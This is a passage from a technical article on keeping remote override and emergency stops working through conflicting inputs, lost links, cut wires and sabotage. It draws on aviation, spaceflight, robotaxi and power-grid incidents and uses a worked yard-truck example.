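The takeover button helps only if a pilot uses it. AirAsia flight QZ8501, an A320, crashed into the Karimata Strait on 28 December 2014. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015). While the aircraft was stalled, the captain pushed his stick forward and the first officer pulled his back. AirlineGeeks' *Final Report of Air Asia Crash Leaves Questions on Pilot Ability* reports that the captain pressed his button twice, for two seconds and five seconds, and that a pilot must hold it for 40 seconds to take over.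 According to FlyByWire Simulations, however, holding the button gives control immediately, and the 40 seconds are needed only to make the change last. If so, the captain had sole control for seven seconds, and the two sticks opposed each other the rest of the time.

Conventional controls do not remove the problem. *Dual inputs*, by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes an Air France Boeing 777 whose pilots both moved the controls for 53 seconds during an approach to Paris in 2022. The two control columns normally move together, but the pilots pushed against each other so hard that the columns separated for 12 seconds. When that happens, the 777 uses the average of the two column positions. Aircraft with conventional controls generally have no alarm to tell the pilots that they are both flying. *Dual inputs* gives a rate of 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on Air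 France's 777s, close to the 0.44 that crews reported on its Airbus aircraft.

Training can make these conflicts less common, but the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, expects them to continue and notes that training does not remove the design weakness. Combining commands would be dangerous for the yard truck. If the operator at one desk steered left around a pedestrian and the operator at the other steered right, adding or averaging their commands would send the truck straight at the pedestrian.

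### The same three cases for each order

The yard truck example shows how well each order of precedence works against an intruder at the side panel, a captured control room and a faulty onboard controller. "Captured" means an attacker can send commands that the truck accepts as genuine. In the machine-first version, the onboard controller is allowed to refuse any command and has no off switch like the F-16's.

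| Case | People on the spot first | Remote station first | Machine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the side panel | The intruder can stop the truck or creep it forward, and the control room cannot override him | The control room can override him if its link works and its operator notices | The controller can refuse to hit an obstacle but may let him creep the truck away |
| Captured control room | A yard worker can stop the truck, if he can safely reach the panel | The attacker has control, and the worker cannot override him | The controller can refuse a collision but may obey an order to block the gate |
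| Faulty onboard controller | The worker or the control room can override it | The control room or the worker can override it | The controller can refuse a stop from either of them |

Each order of precedence does worst when its top-ranked source is faulty or compromised. Ranking a different source first therefore changes which attack or fault matters most, but does not remove the risk. The best choice depends on which source is hardest to compromise and whether someone will be there to use it. There is good reason to rank a ship's engineers first if they are on watch, but a yard worker who has to run alongside a 36-tonne truck to reach its panel is less likely to be able to help.

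The machine-first version also fails when the operator sees a man behind the trailer whom the controller's sensors have missed. A controller that could override her stop command would keep reversing. This is dangerous even if the controller is merely faulty, and more dangerous if the machine has a motive to resist.

The truck could use a different order of precedence for each type of command. It could accept a stop from any source, give the control room precedence for driving, and let the onboard controller refuse only commands to move. The intruder then could not drive the truck while the control room had control. A worker could stop a truck that was obeying a captured control room, and either the worker or the control room could stop a truck with a faulty controller, provided that the stop command did not pass through that controller. The drawback is that an attacker with access to any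 one source could also stop the truck.

Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping. The worker's stop would achieve very little if someone who had captured the control room could cancel it. If the side panel alone were enough to restart the truck, an intruder beside it could cancel a stop ordered by the control room. Requiring both the control room and a person beside the truck to agree would guard against both, much as one version of the Boeing application has a ground crew and officials release the aircraft together. A stopped truck would then stay where it was whenever the control room's link was down, which is usually acceptable in a yard but much less so on a level crossing.

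Letting any command source stop the engine would be a poor rule for aircraft and ships, because an aircraft cannot stand still in the air and a ship that loses thrust in a narrow channel may run aground. Under Regulation 31, a ship's propeller must keep turning as before when the remote control fails, until an engineer takes over.

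## What does the machine do when its link goes silent?

When no valid commands arrive, the machine carries out a preset response, an action its designer stored in it for that situation. A ship, for example, may keep its propeller turning at the last setting. The designer also has to choose how the machine detects a lost link. Both choices have to be right beforehand, because nobody can correct them over a failed link.

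### Detecting a lost link

The station sends the truck a heartbeat, a short message repeated at fixed intervals, so that the truck can tell an idle operator from a dead link. Each valid heartbeat shows that the channel and its sender still work, and the truck restarts a timer when one arrives. If the timer reaches the timeout, the truck starts its preset response.

The program that handles the stop button should also send the heartbeat. Otherwise, heartbeats can keep arriving after the stop-button program has frozen. Each heartbeat should carry a new number or time stamp so that the truck can reject old messages repeated by faulty equipment. The truck should also send heartbeats back, because a radio link can fail in only one direction, and an operator may have a perfect picture from a truck that receives nothing. A heartbeat tests the channel only as far as the program that checks it, so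 it won't detect a broken wire beyond that point.

The repeated control requests in JAUS do part of this job, but their timer counts in whole seconds, and when the timer runs out, the service only releases control. The truck therefore needs a faster heartbeat and its own instruction to brake.

A link can also become useless without going silent. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), counts a link as interrupted if it is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or unable to deliver messages intact. A truck that received every heartbeat three seconds late would pass a check that only counts heartbeats, but its operator could not stop it in time.

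### Five preset responses

Keeping the last command suits machines that would do harm by changing suddenly, such as a ship's engine or a pump that cools a furnace. It works only for a while, and usually on the assumption that somebody will arrive to take over. It would be dangerous for the yard truck, which would hold its last steering angle and speed until it hit something.

Stopping is the safe state for most machines on the ground, including warehouse vehicles, industrial robots and the yard truck. A stationary truck can wait for hours if its brakes hold without power or further commands. Stopping is less safe in some places, such as the entrance to a fire station. The truck could store a map of such places and drive clear of them before it stops, but it would then move for a few more seconds while no remote operator could intervene.

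Many drones return to a stored point when they lose their link, often after climbing to where hills and buildings are less likely to block the signal. To return safely, the drone needs working navigation, enough fuel or battery, and a clear route home. The stored point must also be current, or a drone that took off from a moving ship could return to empty water.

Machines that are routinely out of contact for long periods normally continue the mission. An underwater vehicle loses radio contact when it dives, and a spacecraft may lose it when passing behind a planet. A large unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace may also be safest on its planned route, because air traffic controllers know where it will go and can keep other aircraft away. The risk is that the mission becomes dangerous after the link fails, when nobody can cancel it.

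Ending the flight means deliberately bringing the aircraft down, for instance by stopping its engine, releasing a parachute or, on some rockets, firing explosive charges. This is the safe state only if the area below is empty and letting the aircraft fly on would risk greater harm. A designer would normally require another condition besides silence, such as crossing the edge of a test range, because otherwise an ordinary radio fault could destroy a healthy aircraft.

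A machine can also go through several of these responses in order. A drone might circle for two minutes in case the link recovers, then fly home, and end the flight if it strays over a boundary on the way.

### How long should the truck wait?

Suppose the yard truck is moving at 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour) and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The control room sends 10 heartbeats a second, and the truck starts to brake after *n* missed beats in a row. If the link fails just after a heartbeat arrives, the truck travels for *n*/10 seconds before it brakes. Its stopping distance in metres is

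*5 × n/10 + 5²/(2 × 2) = 0.5n + 6.25*.

Three missed beats give 7.75 metres, and ten give 11.25. These distances leave out the time that the brakes take to grip.

A short timeout stops the truck sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the link loses each heartbeat with probability *p* = 0.1, independently of the others. Let *E(n)* be the average number of beats until *n* in a row go missing. The truck first has to miss *n* − 1 in a row, which takes *E(n − 1)* beats on average. If the next beat also goes missing, which has probability *p*, the truck brakes. If the beat arrives, the count returns to zero and the whole wait begins again. Therefore

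*E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n)*,

which simplifies to

*E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1)/p*.

Since *E(0)* is zero, *E(1)* is 10, *E(2)* is 110 and *E(3)* is 1,110. At ten beats a second, 1,110 beats take 111 seconds.

| Missed beats before braking | Timeout | Distance to stop | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 7.75 m | 111 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 8.75 m | About 3 hours |
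| 7 | 0.7 s | 9.75 m | About 13 days |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 11.25 m | About 35 years |

Each extra beat adds half a metre to the stopping distance and makes false alarms about ten times rarer. Three beats is too few, because the truck would brake for no reason every two minutes. That could cause a collision behind it, and staff would soon look for a way to disable the timeout, much as F-16 pilots switched off warnings that came too early.

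The last column is far too optimistic for most yards, because radio links tend to lose messages in bursts. A truck that passes behind a stack of steel containers may lose every heartbeat until it comes out the other side. After one lost heartbeat, the next is more likely to be lost too, so the probability of ten losses in a row is higher than 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times.

Suppose the link still loses one beat in ten on average, but after any lost beat the next is also lost with probability 0.9. A burst then lasts ten beats on average, and a new one starts about every ten seconds. The probability that a burst reaches ten beats is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With a ten-beat timeout, the truck now has a false alarm about every 26 seconds instead of every 35 years. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a timeout of about 8.7 seconds, and the truck would then need about 50 metres to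 stop.

These burst figures are only an example. To choose a real timeout, engineers need to drive the truck through the worst corners of the yard and record how long each gap lasts, because the average loss rate can hide long gaps. If containers cause the long gaps, a second antenna or another radio network may help more than a longer timeout, provided the two paths don't fail in the same places.

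The truck can also respond in stages, braking gently at 1 metre per second squared after three missed beats and at the full rate after ten. It would then stop in about 9.4 metres instead of 11.25, and a half-second gap would slow it only slightly.

### The aviation rules

ICAO's standards also distinguish a brief interruption from a lost link. When an interruption begins, the system (aircraft, remote pilot station and link) enters a "lost C2 Link decision state" (C2 means command and control). If the link recovers within a set period, called the decision time, the system returns to normal. Otherwise it enters the lost-link state. The standards don't set the decision time in seconds. They require only that it suit the airspace, so a busy airport approach would presumably need a shorter one than open ocean.

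Either the system, automatically, or the pilot can declare the link lost. The aircraft leaves the lost-link state only when the remote pilot acts, even if the radio has already recovered. The JAUS example shows why this rule is useful, because control of the truck returned to an unattended desk when engineers repaired a cable. ICAO also requires an automatic monitor that alerts the pilot if the link is interrupted or the monitor itself fails. Volume VI does not prescribe whether the aircraft returns, continues or ends the flight after the link is lost.

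As of early October 2026, these standards do not yet apply. ICAO's council adopted Volume VI in March 2021 and set it to apply from 26 November 2026. *SD-ATELCOM Volume VI* (2025), the national version from Fiji's civil aviation authority (CAAF), gives the same month.

The companion rules for operators, Annex 6, Part IV, originally had the same starting date, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. That date has probably moved. Diotalevi's *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (2026), written for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended postponing it to November 2030. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) confirms that ICAO's council was due to consider a postponement at its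 session in March and April, and proposes that EU members support it. An ICAO catalogue supplement (2026) lists a second edition of Part IV dated August 2026, which suggests that the council adopted a change, but the entry does not show the new starting date.

The European note lists no amendment to Volume VI for that session, so its November date appears to stand. States could then have standards for the link four years before the operating rules that go with them. Volume VI relies on Annex 6 for matters such as overseeing the companies that provide the link. States will also have to set decision times with little guidance, because ICAO has only recently agreed to develop and publish initial performance values for particular kinds of airspace. Diotalevi warns that delay in the link may even force controllers to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic.

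### The helicopter that did not return

A fault in a preset response can stay hidden until the link fails. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River, Maryland. The aircraft weighed 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kilograms), according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It should have followed its program and flown straight back to the airfield, but FlightGlobal reported that it flew north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

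IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course* says the Fire Scout helicopter flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) and the Navy took about 30 minutes to regain control. The helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operator regained control by moving to another ground control station. The Navy then restricted Fire Scout flights and said it had found a software anomaly.

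The reports differ on what the anomaly did. According to the Navy statement quoted by FlightGlobal, it let the helicopter deviate from its programmed behaviour. IEEE Spectrum says a software problem caused the loss of control itself. Both may be true, since one fault could have affected both the link and the return program. The recovery from another station shows that the helicopter could still receive commands by then, so the first station or its link may have been part of the problem.

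A second, simpler program that needed only the aircraft's position and the boundary of the permitted area could have provided a fallback. It could order a landing or end the flight if the aircraft crossed that boundary. It should run on a separate processor with its own position source, because an error shared with the return program could make both fail. The designer would also have to decide whether a forced landing near the boundary was safer than letting the aircraft fly on.

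Diotalevi reports that ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft has prepared a warning for states and interceptor crews about a risk in sending fighters to meet a runaway aircraft. Its collision-avoidance system stays active when the link is lost, so the aircraft may turn away from any other aircraft that comes close, including an interceptor.

### A satellite and a space probe

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat communications satellite, stopped responding to commands in April 2010 but kept amplifying the signals it received and sending them back to Earth. This was harmless while the satellite stayed in its own position. But Intelsat could no longer fire the thrusters that held it there, so it drifted along the orbit that communications satellites share, and operators of nearby satellites had to take precautions against interference.

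The strong signal from Galaxy 15 showed that its transmitter had power, but not that its computer could carry out a command. A timer that restarts only when the satellite carries out a command would detect this kind of fault. If the timer ran out, the satellite could restart its command electronics and, if that failed, turn off its transmitters. A similar reset happened by accident in December 2010, when Galaxy 15 lost power and its electronics reset. Intelsat could then command it again, more than eight months after the failure.

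Voyager 2, a NASA probe launched in 1977, has a command-loss timer that caused trouble in 1978 but also saved the mission that year. If no command arrived for a week, the onboard computer treated the radio receiver in use as faulty and switched to the spare. In April 1978, controllers busy with its twin, Voyager 1, let a week pass without sending Voyager 2 a command, so the computer switched receivers although the main one was working.

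The spare had a fault of its own and could no longer follow changes in the frequency of the signal from Earth. After some hours the computer switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to run out and reconnect the spare. From then on, they had to calculate the frequency that the damaged receiver would accept and transmit at that frequency.

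An automatic heartbeat every few days would have prevented the first switch. But without the timer, the probe would have stayed connected to a dead receiver, and no command from Earth could have made it change. A probe on a journey of years loses little by waiting a week, though a week would be far too long for a truck. A short timeout would also have forced controllers to contact the probe more often, using antennas that other missions needed.

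### When nobody answers in time

A working link does not help if the person at the other end replies too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Cyprus Mail reported that driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

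Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm what to do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but many asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. In its own explanation, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests, not a loss of radio contact, and did not say how long they were.

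Such a queue can grow quickly. If 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 40 a minute, so they have no trouble with ten. If a blackout raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about five minutes to reach a person.

A heartbeat timer would not detect this, because heartbeats could keep arriving on time. The car needs another timer that starts when it asks a question. If no answer comes in time, it should respond in a way that suits its position, for instance by clearing the junction and parking. That requires the car to judge whether it can move safely, which may be the question it asked.

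Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It said it was giving them information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and revising confirmation procedures that dated from its early, smaller service. This should shorten the queue, but a person will check fewer decisions during an emergency. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for federal rules requiring back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University both want extra permit requirements for large fleets. Their argument is persuasive because requests can rise across a whole fleet at once, a problem that tests with a few cars would not reveal.

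### Weapons that lose contact

An armed machine that continues its mission after losing its link can kill someone when the operator can no longer call off the attack. The US Department of Defense addresses this risk in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. Any later revision would supersede the rules described here.

The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. If communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select and engage new targets by itself. The rule does not stop it from attacking a target that an authorised operator selected before the link failed.

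The directive does not apply the same ban to autonomous weapons, since they are designed to select targets without an operator. Most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The weapons must also complete an attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator before continuing. When the link is down, they can't get instructions, so they must end the attack.

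These limits leave a problem with targets selected before the link failed. A vehicle that was alone when the operator selected it may since have stopped beside a school, and the operator can no longer cancel the attack. Designers could reduce this risk by giving each authorisation a short expiry time, so that the weapon is not allowed to attack once it has been out of contact for too long. As with the truck's timeout, a short expiry time would cancel some legitimate attacks during brief interruptions, and a long one would leave more time for the target's surroundings to change.

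## What does a cut or torn-out wire do to an override?

A stop command travels the last few metres to the yard truck's brake valve as an electric current in a wire, and a heartbeat doesn't check that stretch. A forklift can tear the wire out, vibration can wear through its insulation, and damp can corrode its connector. Whether the truck can still stop after such damage depends on the circuit's design.

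### Current on or current off

In heavy lorries, air pressure applies the brakes during ordinary braking. For parking and emergencies, strong springs apply the brakes and air pressure holds the springs back, so the brakes come on if the air escapes. Suppose the yard truck has spring brakes like these. An electric valve controls their air, and a red button on the truck's side controls the valve through a single wire.

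In an energise-to-stop circuit, no current flows until somebody presses the button, which closes a contact and sends current to the valve to release the air. In a de-energise-to-stop circuit, a constant current keeps the valve from releasing the air until somebody presses the button, which opens the contact and stops the current.

An operator cannot tell the two circuits apart while everything works. The table shows what each does when something breaks. In both, the button sits between the battery's positive side and the valve, and a fuse protects the wire. The truck's metal frame carries the current back to the battery, and engineers call contact between a wire and the frame a short to ground.

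| Fault | Energise-to-stop | De-energise-to-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open wire: the wire to the valve breaks | The button does nothing and the truck keeps moving | The truck brakes at once |
| Short to ground: the wire touches the frame | A press sends the current into the frame and blows the fuse, and the truck keeps moving | The fuse blows and the truck brakes at once |
| Short to the supply: the wire touches another wire that is live | The truck brakes although nobody pressed the button | The valve keeps its current whatever the button does, and the truck keeps moving |
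| Welded contact: the two halves of a closed contact fuse together | The truck stops when somebody presses the button, but the brakes then stay on | The contact cannot open, and the truck keeps moving |

Each circuit fails dangerously in two of the four rows, and none of those faults shows until somebody presses the button. De-energise-to-stop is still the better choice for the truck, because the more likely faults make it stop. Tearing out a wire breaks the circuit, and the loose end may well touch the frame, which is all around it. A short to the supply needs a second, live wire with damaged insulation in the same place. A flat battery also stops the truck, whereas an energise-to-stop button would have no current to send.

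The button's position also matters. If the designer put it between the valve and the frame, a bare wire touching the frame could let current bypass the button. The valve would then stay powered after someone pressed the button, making a short to ground as dangerous as a short to the supply.

De-energise-to-stop causes some unnecessary stops. A loose connector may halt the truck at every pothole, and a tired mechanic may be tempted to bridge the contact with a piece of wire to get through the shift. That repair is a deliberate short to the supply, one of the two faults that prevent this circuit from stopping the truck.

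### Two wires that check each other

A second channel deals with most of the remaining faults. The button has two contacts, each with its own wire and its own valve, and either valve can release the air. Suppose wire A is touching a live wire when somebody presses the button. Valve A still receives current, but wire B goes dead, valve B releases the air, and the truck stops.

A monitor then compares the two channels. It detects that A is live and B is dead, which cannot happen when both are working, and prevents the truck from restarting until someone repairs the fault. Without that block, the truck would restart with only one working channel, and a similar fault in B would disable the button.

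Unless it tests the wires, the monitor detects the fault only when somebody presses the button, which may not happen for months. It can test for shorts by switching off each channel for perhaps a thousandth of a second, too briefly for the valve to move. If the current at the far end of the wire doesn't drop during that gap, the wire is getting current from somewhere else. Channels A and B have to be switched off at different times, because a short between their wires wouldn't show if both were off together.

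These test pulses cannot reveal a welded button contact, because the contact is supposed to be closed during the test. Many emergency-stop buttons have a rigid link that forces the contacts apart, so a hard press can break a light weld. Somebody still has to press the button regularly to check that it works, because faults in rarely used emergency equipment can stay hidden until a disaster, as they did on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

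Two channels also help less if both wires run through the same cable. A forklift that crushes the cable could press both wires against a live one at once, and comparing A with B would then not stop the truck.

### The train that brakes when it comes apart

Railways had the same problem with air hoses in the nineteenth century. In the simplest air brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to push on the brakes of every carriage. If a hose between two carriages comes apart, the air escapes and the driver can no longer use this brake, just as an energise-to-stop circuit can't stop a machine once its wire is cut.

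George Westinghouse, an American engineer, patented an air brake in 1869 and a safer, automatic one in 1872. In the automatic brake, each carriage has its own tank of compressed air, and full pressure in the pipe connecting the carriages keeps the brakes off. When the pressure falls, each carriage applies its brakes with air from its tank. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A parted hose also lets air out, so if the train breaks in two, both halves brake automatically.

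The automatic brake can fail in a way that resembles a short to the supply. Each carriage has a tap, or cock, at either end of the pipe, so that shunters can uncouple it without setting off the brakes. If a shunter joins two hoses but leaves a cock closed, the pipe beyond it stays at full pressure when the driver lets air out at the front, and the carriages there do not brake. In one count of eleven accidents in New Zealand, eight happened because somebody had left a cock closed.

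An invention called Pearson's coupling linked the cocks to the joining of the hoses, so a shunter no longer had to remember the cocks. The yard truck's monitor works similarly, blocking a restart when one channel has failed rather than relying on a mechanic to notice the failure.

### What the standards require of an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) is the international standard for emergency stops. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop function must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode. However, it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as putting out a fire or releasing someone who is trapped.

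Once somebody has pressed the button, no start command may take effect until a person deliberately resets the stop. Resetting must not itself start the machine. If the yard truck followed these rules, an unattended desk that came back online could not set it moving again.

An energise-to-stop circuit is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the stop function always be available, because a broken wire can go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the machine.

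According to ISO, nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing the button. A yard worker who sees a man behind the trailer doesn't have to consider whether the trailer might swing. The designer must consider that in advance, because the stop must not create new hazards. Cutting all power can create one. Some machine tools hold a spinning steel workpiece with an electromagnet, called a magnetic chuck, and would let go of it if the magnet lost power. Equipment like this chuck may have to keep running during the stop, according to ISO 13850.

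The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. If a standard for a particular kind of machine sets different requirements, those requirements take precedence.

ISO 13850 refers to another standard, IEC 60204-1, for the electrical equipment of machines. *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, explains the three ways of stopping a machine in IEC 60204-1.

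- **Category 0** cuts the power to the machine's actuators (its motors and other moving parts) immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

On the yard truck, a category 0 stop cuts the current to the drive motor and the brake valves together, and the springs apply the brakes. The springs are essential because a truck moving at 15 kilometres an hour with only its motor cut would coast for more than 100 metres, assuming rolling resistance slowed it at 0.08 metres per second squared.

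A category 1 stop is smoother but depends on the onboard controller for a little longer. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 1.4 seconds to stop. The designer could therefore add a separate timer that cuts the power after two seconds, even if the controller has crashed and the truck is still moving.

A category 2 stop suits a short pause at a loading dock, but it leaves the motor powered, so a motor fault could move the truck again. Emergency stops therefore use category 0 or 1.

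The 2015 text of ISO 13850 is the third edition, and StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015* lists it as published. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2021) offers the sixth edition of IEC 60204-1, from 2016, with a 2021 amendment. European countries use a modified version, and its Estonian issue, EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), shows that the amendment reached the European text only in 2025. Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 60204-1:2016/AMD1:2021 ED6* (2021), lists a seventh edition of IEC 60204-1 in development.

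### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing away from Singapore when a turbine disc burst in engine No. 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traces the burst to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. The pipe cracked and fed a fire inside the engine. Pieces of the disc went through the wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires.

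The crew landed back at Singapore an hour and three quarters later and tried to shut down the remaining engines. All but one of the cockpit displays then went blank. The fire commander asked the crew by radio to shut down engine No. 1, the outer engine on the left wing. The first officer replied they had already done so, but the commander told him it was still running.

To shut down the engine, the crew had to close a fuel valve in the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. Either of two electric motors could close it. The wires to one ran along the front of the wing, and those to the other ran through the belly and entered the wing by a different route. Large pieces of the disc cut the wires in the wing, and a smaller piece cut those in the belly. The engine's master switch and fire button both relied on this wiring, so neither could close the valve. In the terms of the wire-fault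 table, both channels of an energise-to-stop circuit had an open wire.

So Airbus had kept the two routes apart, as a designer of paired channels should. The official guidance for such bursts recommended this separation but considered each size of fragment in a separate scenario. The damage exceeded what the guidance predicted, and the ATSB recommended that the European and American regulators take that damage into account.

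Meanwhile, fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the temperature of a brake on the same side had passed 900 °C. The crew tried the master switch again, then the fire button and the extinguishers. Later they tried circuit breakers and tried to move fuel away from the engine, but nothing worked. Cut wires don't explain all of these failures. One of the extinguishers still had an intact wire but did not discharge, and the investigators could not find out why.

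The crew judged it safer to keep the passengers on board than to send them down the escape slides beside a running engine and leaking fuel. The first passengers left by stairs on the right about 50 minutes after landing, and the last left about an hour later. The airport's fire service had no procedure for stopping an engine that the cockpit could not control. Firefighters could not stop it with water, but they succeeded with foam about three hours after landing.

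Engines had also kept running after earlier accidents. In 1982, the nose of a DC-10 broke off when the aircraft ran off a runway into water, and one engine stayed in full reverse thrust for about half an hour, interfering with two escape slides. In 2007, an Airbus A340 hit a wall during ground tests at Toulouse, and one of its engines ran for nine hours, until the fuel in its feed tank ran out.

### Why the engine kept running

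Airbus could have fitted a fuel valve that works like the truck's spring brakes and closes when it loses current. The burst would then have shut down engine No. 1 as well as destroying No. 2, leaving the damaged aircraft with no working engine on its left wing. Instead, No. 1 ran for the rest of the flight, and the captain could still control its thrust. On the approach he balanced it against No. 4 on the right wing and used No. 3 to adjust speed.

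Aviation rules support this choice. An earlier American rule on engine controls, which Pilotfriend reproduces, required that a loss of power or data from the aircraft not cause an unacceptable change in thrust or prevent the engine from continuing to run safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since amended the rule in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Control System Requirements* (2008).

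Accidents in small piston-engined aircraft show the danger of the opposite behaviour. The pilot has a mixture control that sets the proportion of fuel to air and, at one end of its travel, cuts off the fuel. In a proposed rule, the FAA cites an NTSB analysis of 54 accidents between 1971 and 1981 that involved problems with this control's linkage. In most of them, the linkage had slipped or failed and the control had moved to the cut-off position, which had the same effect as a command to stop the engine in flight.

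At least one airliner besides the A380 has an energise-to-stop engine control. *Supporting technical information*, from Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), describes a three-engined aircraft on which the failure of a power wire would prevent the shutdown of engine 2. A tripped circuit breaker would do the same.

Keeping the engine running makes sense in flight, because a crew can usually cope for a while with an engine that won't shut down but may not be able to restart one that has stopped. The exception is an engine fire, when the crew urgently needs to close the fuel valve. After landing, the aircraft no longer needs thrust, and a running engine endangers the passengers and firefighters around it.

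A designer might therefore make the valve stay open in the air and close on the ground if its wires fail. But the valve would then need a reliable signal showing whether the aircraft had landed, and that signal also travels by wire. On Qantas flight 32, electrical damage froze one speed signal at "higher than 50 knots", so the electrical system stayed in its flight setting after landing and many displays went blank. A fuel valve using the same signal would have stayed open. A false "on the ground" signal would be much worse, because it could shut down a healthy engine at 7,000 feet. The design should therefore treat a doubtful signal as meaning that the aircraft is still flying, so it might not help in an accident like this one.

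A shut-off handle outside the aircraft would avoid that problem, since only people on the ground could reach it. It could not be on the engine, because ICAO advises firefighters to stay at least 7.5 metres from the intake of a running engine. A handle further away would need its own cable or rod to the valve, and debris could cut that too. It would still give firefighters something to try before three hours had passed.

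Different parts of one aircraft may also need different responses. The burst on flight 32 cut wires to the slats, movable surfaces on the front edge of the wing that help an aircraft fly slowly. The slats' brakes, which come on when they lose power, locked the slats in place. Locking them was sensible because slats that extend on only one wing can roll the aircraft, and a crew can land without slats at a higher speed.

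The yard truck should normally brake when its stop wire breaks, but on a level crossing the same spring brakes would hold it in the path of a train. The driver of an ordinary lorry would try to clear the rails before stopping. If the truck is expected to cross railway lines, its designer could have it test its stop circuit before entering the crossing, and could add a manual brake release that people beside the truck can reach, so that another vehicle can tow it clear.

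## What happens when someone sabotages the command channel?

A saboteur can choose which part of the command channel to damage and when, unlike a forklift that accidentally tears out a brake wire. Most of the protections described so far assume that faults happen by chance and usually one at a time, so they may work much less well against sabotage.

### How sabotage differs from an accident

Suppose the yard truck has a main radio link and a backup, each out of service 1% of the time, and warehouse staff cross the truck's lane only during a 20-minute shift change each day. If the outages are independent, both links are down together for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. On average, 44 seconds of that would fall during a shift change. But a saboteur who can disable both links can do so during a shift change every time, and the calculation doesn't show how likely that is.

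A saboteur can try to disable several command links at once by attacking something they share, such as a computer, a power supply or a password. A single event that disables several supposedly independent channels is called a common-cause failure. It can also happen by accident, as when a lightning strike burns out both of a machine's radios.

When the command channel fails by accident, the operator's screen usually goes blank or freezes, so she at least knows something is wrong. An attacker may be able to suppress the alarms or leave a normal-looking picture on the screen. He can also obstruct the repair or attack again after it, whereas an accidental fault normally stays fixed once repaired.

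The machine's preset response can also help the attacker. If the truck brakes after a second without a signal, anyone who can jam the link can stop it without stealing a password. Braking is usually still the better choice, because a truck that kept driving while jammed would be more dangerous. But the designer should treat the preset response as a command that a stranger can give, and consider what would happen if someone triggered it while the truck was on a level crossing.

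### Poland, 29 December 2025

*Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's national computer-security response team, CERT Polska, describes an attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on a single day, during cold weather and snowstorms. Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. A device there, called a remote terminal unit, sends measurements to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The attackers disabled these units, so the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

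Such substations commonly have a main and a backup connection to the grid operator. Both lead to the same terminal unit and are useless when it stops working, so the attackers had found a common cause of failure.

At some farms they also destroyed data on the local computers that display the state of the substation, so a technician who drove out to take over might not have been able to see it there either. In two cases they shut down protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty equipment. A farm can run for some time without remote control, but a fault could do much more damage without a working relay. The attackers also reset communication equipment and changed its passwords, which CERT Polska thinks they did to delay the repair.

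The immediate harm was small. Poland's transmission system operator saw no effect on grid stability, and CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have threatened it at the time. The harm was limited partly because the attackers did not interrupt generation, although they had enough access to do so. It also helped that the grid was not carrying too much power that day. If it had been, the operators would have needed to order the farms to cut their output, and the farms would not have received the order.

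On the same day, the attackers tried to erase data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt.

### What the August 2026 follow-up changed

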